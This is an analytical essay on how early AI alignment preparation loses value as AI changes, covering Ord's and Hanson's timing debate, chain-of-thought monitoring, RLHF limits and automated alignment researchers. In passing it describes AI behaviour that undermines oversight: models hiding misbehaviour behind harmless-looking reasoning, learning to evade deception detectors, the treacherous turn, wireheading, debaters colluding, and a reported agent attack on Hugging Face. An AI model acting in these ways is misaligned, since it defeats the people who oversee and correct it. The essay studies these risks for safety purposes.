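# How Early Alignment Preparation Goes Out of Date

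## What is prepared, and how AI has changed under it

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers do much of this work for systems that nobody has built yet, so they have to guess what those systems will be like. Starting early gives them more time, but it also leaves more time for AI to change in ways that make their work a poor fit.

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems they considered ready for experiments. They illustrated many of the problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the faster way across the room, or switch off its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess. Their examples of recent progress were computer vision, self-driving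 cars, video games and Go. For concreteness, they limited the discussion to supervised learners, which learn from labelled examples, and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal. They added that other paradigms were possible and would probably have similar problems.

The leading systems of 2026 are language models, which are not much like the robot. They learned first from an enormous amount of text and then from long practice on tasks with checkable results. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 on this kind of practice to improve the code their models wrote. He puts the turning point in November 2025, when coding agents went from often working to mostly working and programmers could rely on them daily. A researcher who spent 2016 designing safeguards for a robot among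 vases would have to check in 2026 which of them still applied.

### What people prepare, and for which moment

Alignment preparation means the techniques, datasets, tests, plans and trained people that stand ready before the AI systems they are meant for exist.

One technique in the 2016 list shows how such work depends on assumptions. To keep the robot from wrecking its surroundings, a designer could subtract from its reward a penalty that grows with d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the environment's present state, s_i, and its starting state, s_0. Amodei and colleagues saw that this version fails because the robot would resist every change, including changes that other people make. They suggested comparing the future that the robot's actions lead to with the future in which it stays passive. But it is hard to define "passive" for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The result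 also depends on how the designer describes the environment, since a spinning fan may count as constant or as always changing. All versions of the idea assume an environment whose states a designer can describe and compare, which is easy enough in a simulated room.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an example of prepared tests, is a suite of reinforcement-learning environments, each built to bring out a particular safety problem. It was modeled on the collections of games and simulators that had spurred research on making agents more capable. The suite left out interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking its work is expensive).

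One prepared plan is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Shah, Irpan and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour an "anytime" approach, meaning measures that a developer could quickly add to existing training methods. They define misalignment more narrowly than in everyday use, as cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They count harm that the system did not foresee as a mistake.

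Early alignment preparation is meant for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term became common through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name. In 2016 Karnofsky explained in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* that he wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Three years later his colleague Muehlhauser admitted in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Karnofsky had defined transformative AI by the size of its effect and left open what kind of system would produce it, which causes much of the difficulty of preparing for it.

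Crunch time is the short period just before transformative AI, perhaps a few months or a few years, when safety work matters most and people must do it fast. Much preparation is for the people who will be working then.

### How AI has changed since 2013

A paradigm is the architecture and training method that leading AI systems share at a given time. A paradigm shift is a change in either that is large enough that earlier techniques may no longer apply. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divide the recent history of AI into an era of simulation, an era of human data, and an era of experience that they believe is now beginning. Both are known for their work in reinforcement learning, which their account favors, and they call their chronology a sketch. However, other accounts place the breaks between eras at roughly the same points.

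From about 2013 to 2019, the most striking results came from agents that learned in games and simulators. The agent takes an action, the simulator returns a new situation and a reward (points, or a win), and the learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to choose actions that earned more. Because the simulator takes little computing power to run and its rules never change, an agent can play against itself for as long as computing power is available. Silver and Sutton list Atari games, Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the games in which such methods matched or beat people. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* places AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in this era. According to Silver and Sutton, these agents never moved from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life, where it is unclear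 what to reward.

Large language models became the dominant kind of AI from about 2020; TechRepublic dates the era of human data from GPT-3. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) describes the recipe every large laboratory was using by the start of 2025. In pretraining (GPT-2 and GPT-3, around 2020), a laboratory trains a network to predict the next piece of text over a vast collection of human writing. It then trains the network further on examples of good answers (around 2022). In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, also from around 2022), people compare the model's outputs, a separate network learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the model trains on those predictions as its reward.

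The final stage of that recipe kept changing. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, which replaces human raters with criticism from an AI system guided by written principles. It then lists direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward network and became the usual choice for open-source models in 2023 and 2024. Silver and Sutton see a drawback in all methods that rely on human judgement, because a model rewarded by human raters cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate.

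The most recent change dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews the field every December, counts this as the start of the "reasoning" models. Developers give these models problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and reward them for right answers without showing them how to reach those answers. With enough practice, the models begin to work through a problem at length before answering, and this written working is called the chain of thought. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems in a formal language. It began with around a hundred thousand proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Coding agents learn in a similar way, by running their code and seeing the results.

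Karpathy describes this training on checkable rewards as a new major stage added to the existing ones. Laboratories still pretrain on human text, so the leading systems of 2026 get their knowledge the way earlier language models did, while part of their training is closer to that of the game-playing systems. The researcher who was studying reinforcement-learning agents in 2016 saw the field turn away from them, then saw reinforcement learning return in a different kind of system. Prepared work can apparently fall out of use and become relevant again, rather than steadily losing relevance.

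The number of paradigm shifts in this history depends on how broadly one defines a paradigm. Shah and colleagues define the current one by three broad ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capability, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. They give both language models and the Go program of 2016 as examples, so by their definition there has been no shift. They also regard reasoning models as chatbots with somewhat higher capabilities. *Punctuated Equilibria* instead treats each new tuning method as a paradigm and claims that each has given way faster than the one before. Its own dates only weakly support that claim, because it places Constitutional AI in 2022 and 2023 and direct preference optimisation in 2023 and 2024, while the phase that began in 2024 was still going when the paper appeared in March 2026.

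Counting by architecture and training method gives an intermediate number, with one clear shift around 2020 and a partial one from late 2024, which is partial because the older training stages stayed in place. Depending on the count, a technique from 2016 that still works in 2026 has survived no shifts, about two, or several, so anyone estimating how well preparation lasts has to say which count they are using.

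### Architecture, training method and capability

People often talk about "new AI" as if everything about it were new at once. Three things can change separately.

Architecture is the structure of a network's computation. A transformer, the design of most current language models, lets each position in a text draw directly on the positions before it, giving more weight to those that matter for the next prediction. A recurrent or state-space model (RWKV and Mamba are the best-known recent ones) reads the text in order and keeps an internal summary that it updates at every step. A text-diffusion model starts from noisy or blank text and refines many positions at a time over several passes, instead of writing from beginning to end.

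Diffusion models are a mixed case. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a diffusion model may still have a transformer as its backbone and differ mainly in how it learns and produces text. A smaller change is the mixture of experts, used in many current transformers, in which several small sub-networks replace one block of the network and a router picks a few of them for each input. Barez and colleagues report designs with 8 to 256 experts or more.

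The training method is the signal the network learns from, such as the next word, a human preference, or a test that passes or fails. Capability is what the finished system can do.

One of these can change while the others mostly stay the same. Developers can raise capability simply by training larger models with more data and computation. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and studies in which language models improved smoothly with size, data and computation. In 2025 the training method changed while much else did not. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, saw models of about the same size as before going through much longer runs of reinforcement learning. A laboratory could also change the architecture alone, replacing the transformer with a state-space model and training it on the same text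 in the same way, in the hope that it would do the same things with less computation.

Different kinds of preparation are vulnerable to different changes in AI. Barez and colleagues say that most tools for looking inside neural networks were developed on transformers, so those tools depend on that architecture. Human supervision is more sensitive to gains in capability, because people struggle to check work that is beyond them. Methods that rely on reading a model's chain of thought work only if training keeps producing models that reason in words, but Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for machine thought.

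### The trade-off

Preparing early leaves more time before crunch time, but it means preparing for AI systems nobody has seen. It becomes clearer what those systems will be like as crunch time approaches, when there is less time left to prepare.

Shah and colleagues face the same choice, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Research on future problems may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary, but they think waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They therefore work now on risks from systems they can foresee growing out of present ones, and put off others, such as an AI system that edits its own weights (the numbers that training sets inside a network), until there is more evidence. They argue that a safeguard is much easier to design once people know how the dangerous capability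 comes about. They state that this approach assumes AI capability will not make large sudden jumps, and that a risk put off today will become visible before it does harm. Someone who expects such jumps would put off fewer risks.

People can roughly estimate both sides of the trade-off. The gain depends on how many steps of a research programme have to come one after another, and on how long a newcomer takes to become a useful researcher. To estimate the loss, they can check how much of what researchers had ready in 2016 or 2020 is still used, and express the result as the fraction of a piece of work's usefulness that disappears each year. A technique that lost a tenth of its usefulness every year would keep about a third of it after ten years, while one that lost a quarter every year would keep about a twentieth. These rates are invented for illustration, but they would have led a researcher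 deciding in 2016 whether to start at once or wait to quite different choices.

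## What an early start gains

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work against a distant danger does the most good. Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord described one effect, nearsightedness, that makes work more valuable the later it comes, and four that can make early work more valuable: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

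### Ord's five effects

The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. By the end it may be clear that another risk or a different part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have known more if she had waited. The 2016 idea of penalising a robot for disturbing its surroundings was also early work that could turn out to be misdirected.

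Correcting a field's direction, by contrast, is worth more the earlier it happens, because all the later work benefits. Suppose a hundred people are working on the wrong problem. Someone who points this out twenty years before the deadline redirects 2,000 years of labour, and someone who points it out two years before redirects 200. Ord's own example was that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, might be building up specialists in one risk when they should be keeping their labour flexible. AI safety did change course soon after he wrote. *Timeline of AI safety* lists a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter in 2015, which both made the subject more mainstream. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and gave considerably more from about then.

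Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better use of time or political influence. Organisations can make similar gains, above all by becoming less likely to collapse. A student who learned to train reinforcement-learning agents in 2016 has had ten years to use the skill, most recently on language models. What she learned about particular games is probably much less useful.

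Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money in the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, and so buy twice as much work in two or three decades. A movement whose recruits recruit others can grow by double-digit percentages a year, until the most interested people have joined and growth slows. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. That depends heavily on how many years the movement has to grow. If an hour of recruiting brings in one hour of work, and that work grows with the movement at 20 per cent a year, it reaches about six hours after ten years and a hundred after about 25. Ord also warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

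Serial depth is the number of steps that people must take one after another. For example, nobody can study how a model learns to evade a lie detector until someone has built the detector. Research that needs many such steps may have to start early, because adding people at the end helps less and less. Ord was least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most, and he did not know how early research needed to begin or whether the benefit outweighed the risk of working on the wrong problem.

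### Two tenfold guesses

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that labour spent on growth, or on steering people in a better direction, was worth ten times as much. He does not spell out the baseline, but if both figures share one, an early hour of recruiting was worth over a hundred early hours of specific research.

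He did not calculate either number, but a tenth is not hard to reach. He names four ways the research could lose value: it may address the wrong risk, it may address the right risk in the wrong way, other people may do it anyway, or later tools may make it much easier. If each leaves 56 per cent of the value, all four together leave about 10 per cent. Only some of that loss comes from AI changing its form, so the figure cannot be directly converted into a yearly loss for prepared techniques.

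Ord's advice also depended on how far off he expected the risk to be. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, in which the median estimate for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among leading AI researchers. He therefore expected 25 to 35 years to pass before most of the risk arrived. He advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most object-level research (work on the risk itself) to later decades. Nearsightedness is less of a problem when building up money, influence and committed supporters, because people can direct them to whatever proves to matter.

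He allowed that some early research would be needed to find out whether a risk was credible, to win academic respect, and to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. In each case he valued the research for its effect on direction or growth.

People who replied to Ord in 2014 gave research a larger role than he did. One commenter argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like talking. The same commenter thought that concrete work teaches things theorising would not, and that it can be wise to use labour while it is available, because movements disband and people lose interest. Another pointed out that AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty. If most safety research was going to happen after the first twenty years, an early researcher would contribute a much larger share of the total if AI arrived in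 ten. Ord's horizon was a median, and his tenfold discount would have been much smaller if AI came early.

### The case for early research

In 2015, sceptics of early alignment research argued that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them. They thought an attempt to make AI safe seventy years in advance might look just as silly.

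The defenders replied that they wanted to find problems that would affect broad classes of minds however engineers built them, not to design the morals of machines in 2075. People with electrodes in the brain's reward centres will press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. Any system that learns from reward could in principle do the same by seizing control of its own reward signal, which is called wireheading. If a system multiplies the size of a payoff by its probability, anyone can steer it by promising a large enough payoff, however unlikely. The defenders thought it would be very surprising if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal decision-making, and developers did go on to use reinforcement learning.

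Early alignment researchers also had reasons not to leave these problems to better-informed successors. Evidence from weak systems might be misleading, because an AI that cures diseases in acceptable ways while people can stop it might use unacceptable ones once they can't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. AI might also go from human level to far beyond it in days or months, leaving no time to study the systems that mattered. And some problems take a long time to solve. Philosophers had been discussing Pascal's Wager, which involves an enormous but improbable payoff, for about 345 years without finding a fully general solution. AI researchers have also underestimated how long problems take. At the 1956 Dartmouth conference, they gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language.

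Much of this is compatible with Ord's advice, because working out which problems exist is a kind of course setting. The two sides disagree about whether to start solving the problems as well. The argument from slowness is the one that supports starting on solutions, and it concerns serial depth, which Ord had doubts about.

### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson drew the opposite conclusion in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), which compared future AI systems with firms, cities and nations. These are already more powerful than any individual, and in a sense smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep most of them in check. Whoever builds an AI system also has good reason to keep it under control, because the builder bears much of the loss if control fails. Since people understood so little about the design and motives of future systems, Hanson thought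 it was fine to mostly wait and deal with problems as they came up.

He allowed one main exception, a sudden local takeoff, or "foom". A small team's AI finds a large improvement to its own design, uses it to find more, and within hours to months is better at theft or at innovation than the rest of the world put together. No law or competitor could then restrain it, and safety would depend on whether it started from a safe design. Hanson thought this unlikely. (Some people also want to keep permanent control over all later generations, human or artificial. He considered that very hard and not obviously worth doing.)

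In 2019 Robin Hanson applied the argument to field-building, which Ord had recommended doing first. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he asked his interviewers to imagine setting people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. "Building up a field way in advance is crazy", he said, unless the time it takes roughly matches the time until it is needed. He believed human-level AI was at least a century away. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) added that detailed knowledge of concrete systems had usually been the key to controlling them, and that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later.

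*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a direct reply to his 2017 post, gives reasons for urgency that do not depend on a foom. Property rights may not hold up when AI systems are far more capable than people, even if many such systems develop side by side. Safety is also an extra design constraint, probably a demanding one, so if the first capable systems are unsafe, safe ones may never catch up. And people could lose control of the economy over a period that is short by human standards, even if it is long for machines.

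The discussion underneath turned to what a person saves by waiting. Hanson had said that resources grow when people delay spending them. The reply was that this is true of money, but researchers cannot create more future alignment researchers by not working today. Funders would not be much better placed, because once the warning signs were clear there would be plenty of money, and the difficulty would be turning it into qualified people, as it already was. Hanson answered that if no resources could be moved from one time to another, there was nothing to discuss. He still wanted a few people to track the problem, and thought the calls for more than that came largely from people who would be paid with the money.

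Hanson's rule about fields and Ord's advice about growth share the goal of having a field ready in time. In practice, the two men disagreed mostly about how much time was left. Hanson's rule implies waiting if there is a century to go, but starting at once if there are only a dozen years and the field takes about ten to establish.

### Whether money can replace time

Hanson had another reason to wait, which does not depend on the date. In the same discussion he argued that solving problems depends mostly on total resources and much less on time. Some problems do take a certain amount of time whatever the resources, but he did not think alignment was one of them.

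One commenter replied that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed, based on software development, that output grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. A good argument on Hanson's side was that some problems, such as public-key encryption, need a single breakthrough that a small team could make. Each extra team then has its own chance of making it, so more money does speed up progress.

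An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose researchers want a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its supervisors, and the work takes six steps:

1. Train models with a known hidden aim.
2. Build a detector and try it on them.
3. Work out why it misses some of them.
4. Redesign it.
5. Train models against the new detector to see whether they learn to evade it.
6. Try it on a leading system.

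Each step takes at least eight months, because training runs take time and people need to understand one result before they can plan the next experiment. Each step also includes 40 person-months of work that a team can divide. With N people, the six-step programme takes 6 × (8 + 40/N) = 48 + 240/N months. One person would need 24 years, ten people would need six, and a hundred would need a little over four. No team, however large, could finish in less than four years.

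If the laboratory starts one year before the deadline, it will finish the first step and get halfway through the second. It could try to save time by starting later steps before the earlier ones have finished. If every step had three possible outcomes and someone could list them in advance, 364 teams (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) could work on every branch at once. But the redesign in step four depends on a flaw that nobody knows about until step three. Research is usually worth doing because nobody can list its outcomes in advance, so no amount of money could buy the result in the last year. Only shortening the steps would help, which is one reason some people hope to hand unfinished research to automated researchers.

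How common such problems are in alignment is an open question. Ord's couple of years and the four years here are roughly similar, though, and neither justifies starting decades ahead. Serial depth is a strong reason to start a particular piece of research some years before crunch time, but a weak reason to have started in 2014 if transformative AI was going to arrive in 2045.

### The decade in hindsight

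In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, featured Ord's essay again after twelve years. He asked whether the movement had allocated its resources well, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of its community. He also polled readers on whether it should have invested more in community growth over the last decade, at the expense of research.

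The three commenters only partly answered him. Mjreard leaned towards agreeing, saying that the movement was short of the talent and power that big problems demand, and that other projects had several times drawn people and money away from things that were growing well. He was wary of being very confident, since that would mean questioning "a pretty marked success". Ulf Graf thought it might have been worth investing in growth as The School for Moral Ambition does, and credited that organisation with getting Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer came largely from her view that people who expect AI very soon dominate the discussion too much.

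Rough counts put the number of people working full time on AI safety at about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. That is growth of about 40 per cent a year, comfortably within the range Ord had hoped for. The number doing technical research doubled from about 300 to 600, while the number in policy and other non-technical work grew fivefold, from about 100 to 500. Ord's own experience also fits his advice. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. That field now has hundreds of practitioners.

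None of this proves that research should have waited, because nobody knows how many of those people would have come if there had been no research to join. Ord's discount would have postponed object-level work like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but that paper also gave machine-learning researchers a way into the field, which is the exception he had allowed for. The commenter who told Ord in 2014 that a movement needs research to form around had a point, and nothing in the following decade weakened it.

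The biggest change is in the time horizon. In 2014 Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, twelve years off, with an 80 per cent interval from three years to a hundred. The decade he had set aside mainly for recruiting and course setting ended in 2024, so by his own schedule the balance should already have moved towards direct research. He adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work now even more valuable.

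Even so, he thinks people working on transformative AI undervalue projects that take five years or more to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. In July 2026 he told the podcaster Wiblin that work aimed at an early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the time when society is least ready. He proposed that different people specialise in different horizons, so that they do not all bet on the same one.

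A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should prepare for AI to arrive early. They give a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance that it will within five. They also argue that work aimed at an early date tends to stay useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if AI comes early.

If a well-staffed team started the six-step programme today, it would finish in late 2030. On Ord's figures, it would have about an 80% chance of finishing before transformative AI. But on the commenter's figures, it would have only slightly better than even odds of finishing before AI systems took over AI research, which is an earlier milestone. A team that waited until late 2028 for a clearer view would finish in late 2032 at the earliest, and the commenter thinks AI will more likely than not have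 automated the research by then.

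## The ways prepared work stops being useful

If a team starts the six-step programme today and has a reliable deception test by late 2030, the test could still be useless for any of four unrelated reasons. It may rely on a model's chain of thought, which the models of 2030 may not write. It may depend on people labelling answers as honest or dishonest, which people may be unable to do for the problems those models work on. Automated researchers may need only a weekend to build a better test. Or the danger may come from a developer who never runs the test.

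Ord listed some of the ways that research loses value, but he treated working on the right risk in the wrong way as a single item. A technique can fail because developers change how they build AI, or because AI becomes more capable. A design change can make a technique worthless within one model release, while increasing capability usually makes it less effective over several releases.

### When the feature it relies on disappears

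Most techniques act on a particular feature of an AI system. If developers stop building systems with that feature, the technique has nothing to act on, however good it was.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest example. A person or a second model reads a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fragile opportunity. Developers could remove it by moving to latent reasoning, which never appears in words. They could also spoil it through training alone, because a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to write harmless reasoning and misbehave anyway. Outsiders cannot always tell whether developers are doing this. After reading Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4, the safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that it did not understand whether the company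 intentionally trains on the chain of thought.

People can look for this weakness in advance by asking what a technique minimally requires of an AI system. One researcher did this when deciding whether to work on language models, in case the first AI capable of taking over turned out to be something else. It might learn by updating a memory instead of its weights, or be a group of agents far more capable than any one member. In the discussion that followed, some methods were found to need written reasoning, many to need only a system that learns by training, and a few to need only a program running on a computer.

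| Technique | What people do | Least it needs from the AI | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read the model's working for signs of trouble | Written reasoning | The writing reflects how the model reached its answer |
| RLHF | Train on a reward learned from people's comparisons | A system that learns by training | People can tell better answers from worse ones |
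| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels | A system that learns by training | The strong model is not too far ahead of its supervisor |
| Representation engineering | Find the pattern of activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it | A system that learns by training and has internal activity people can read | The concept has a stable place in the network |
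| Automated behavioural audits | Have an AI auditor invent situations that might bring out bad behaviour | A program that responds to messages | The system behaves the same way outside tests |
| Access control | Limit which files, tools and networks the system can reach | A program running on a computer | The system cannot get around the limits |

The researcher looked through recent papers from Anthropic and from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and concluded that most of the work that isn't about chain of thought could be repeated on systems other than language models. Behavioural tests would run unchanged. Researchers could train a new kind of system to pursue a hidden aim, as they have with language models, and see which auditing methods uncover it. They might even reuse the environments from an experiment in which a model learned to cheat for reward and then began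 to misbehave more widely. In these cases, mostly the experimental design would carry over. Researchers would need to check the findings again, though coding agents could do much of the rerunning.

Some interpretability work might survive too. Many methods split a network's activity into parts, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher expected this approach to work on any general AI, because no single task needs everything the system knows. They had no similar reason to expect representation engineering to carry over.

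Work on the chain of thought was the main exception. Another exception was recontextualisation, which changes the prompts attached to training examples and may not suit an AI with an unusual kind of memory. The researcher worried more that a new kind of AI would generalise from its training differently. A questionnaire that reliably picks out flattering language models might predict nothing about the new AI, and faults that researchers train into it on purpose might not resemble the faults it would develop by itself. The whole argument also depended on people being able to train the new systems to do specific things, and on the systems not being wildly superhuman. The first condition matters a lot, because a method that needs only training will obviously still work if training does.

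Even research that does not transfer directly could help if trustworthy language models monitor their successors or do safety research on them. The language models would also speed up their successors' development.

One commenter expected AI architectures to change gradually. Developers can add new kinds of layer to a transformer and later remove the old ones, until it is unclear whether the model is still a transformer. Language models may also remain for a time as components of larger systems. If the commenter is right, alignment techniques will become less useful gradually, and researchers will have some warning.

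Techniques that share an assumption go out of date together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together. The paper checks seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and finds that RLHF, its variant with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation have nearly all their weaknesses in common, because all three depend on the usual sequence of training stages. Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. But some cases are clear. For example, ten ways of reading a chain of thought offer little more protection than one against latent reasoning, which doesn't appear in the text they read.

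Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if progress within the current paradigm stalls, much of their research will matter less, though the danger will also be smaller. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, they say, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to rethink their approach from the start.

### When capability outgrows an assumption

A technique can also stop working even when systems are still built the same way. RLHF needs people who can recognise a good answer. If raters comparing a right answer with a wrong one choose the right one with probability p, right answers win by a margin of 2p − 1. When raters are right 95 per cent of the time, the margin is 0.9 and training strongly favours right answers. At 60 per cent the margin is only 0.2, and at 50 per cent the comparisons give no information about which answer is right. Below 50 per cent, which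 can happen when the wrong answer is more persuasive, training rewards the model for misleading people.

How soon this happens depends on how much easier it is to check a piece of work than to do it. A person who could never have found a proof may still be able to check it line by line. Advice on running a company is harder to check because its results take years to appear and have many causes. Dung and Mai point out that if there are many fields where checking work is not much easier than doing it, RLHF will break down in those fields well before AI is far beyond human level.

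The methods meant to replace human checking also depend on assumptions. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a less capable supervisor, such as last year's model, so a sudden large jump in capability would leave the supervisor too far behind to give useful labels. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood and the two systems do not secretly cooperate. Dung and Mai also think there is probably some level of capability at which people could no longer follow the argument, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between humans, whatever its format.

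Shah and colleagues want AI to help humans supervise sufficiently powerful systems. They think an overseer can keep up with a moderately more capable system, even if the same methods would fail against superintelligence. That makes a gradual loss of oversight easier to plan for than the disappearance of a feature. People can track how raters' accuracy falls as tasks get harder, provided they have reliable answers to compare against.

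It is harder to measure whether a technique developed on one model would have prevented a serious failure in a much more capable one. One commenter called this the most important question in alignment that experiments can answer. They imagined researchers who could experiment only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for one to five years, and asked whether those researchers could have found techniques that would have prevented the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If they could not, the commenter would have almost no hope that a superintelligence could be aligned on the first attempt.

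### When others would have done it, or it becomes cheap

Prepared work can be sound and still add nothing, because the same result would have existed without it. Dung and Mai note that RLHF is commercially valuable, since it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people. Companies would want it even if they had no interest in preventing catastrophes. Anyone who perfects a technique like that early has mostly sped up work that companies would have paid for anyway.

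Later tools may also make the work so easy that the early effort adds little. Some researchers expect this to happen to much of alignment research, which they think will be easier once there are powerful AI systems to experiment on and automated researchers to run the experiments. Whether they are right depends on how human work and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simplified models of this.

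In the additive picture, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it does not matter who does it. Suppose people produce 10 units of research before crunch time and AI systems produce 1,000 during it. The early work is then about 1 per cent of the total. If AI systems produce 10,000 units, it is about 0.1 per cent.

In the multiplicative picture, people direct AI researchers as a professor directs graduate students, and output is limited by how well they choose problems and judge results. If unprepared people have a multiplier of 1 and well-prepared people 1.5, then 1,000 units of AI labour produce 1,000 units of output without preparation and 1,500 with it. With 10,000 units of labour, the figures are 10,000 and 15,000. Early preparation accounts for a third of the well-prepared group's output, however much the AI systems do.

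Early work multiplies the value of later AI labour only if it makes people better at directing and judging that labour. A dataset that taught nobody anything only adds to the total. One reader asked whether current safety research therefore matters more for training researchers than for its findings, and was told that both matter. Another said that language models multiply a person's competence, which can be negative. This reader could get value from a model only on subjects they almost understood already, because it usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a correct one. Someone whose competence is negative would do more harm with more AI labour.

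A sceptic of the multiplicative picture doubted that human supervision would hold research back for long. Someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem at crunch time could study that problem now, to supervise the work better, or work on scalable oversight, which would let a laboratory use a more powerful AI at the same level of risk. The sceptic preferred oversight because it would help with everyone's problems. The other side replied that nobody has a scientific way to measure that risk, and that finding one takes the same basic research the sceptic wanted to put off.

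The sceptic would still work before crunch time on making it safe to hand research to AI, on problems that AI will be slow to speed up (such as conceptual questions and policy), and on hard problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can take over.

### What automated researchers can already do

In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that fixes safety failures in language models with minimal human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* presented a study of agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that study in full in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the approach on a much wider set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

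They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them fix ten failures, one at a time, in small open models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised harmful request succeeds;
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing;
- power seeking;
- deception, or stating something the model privately knows to be false;
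- hallucination, or making claims that a given source does not support;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for what the user actually wants;
- concealing uncertainty.

Four agents first wrote a survey of the published methods. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a researcher read the survey and the others' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how it performed. A monitoring model checked the code, the researcher trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The researchers were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data.

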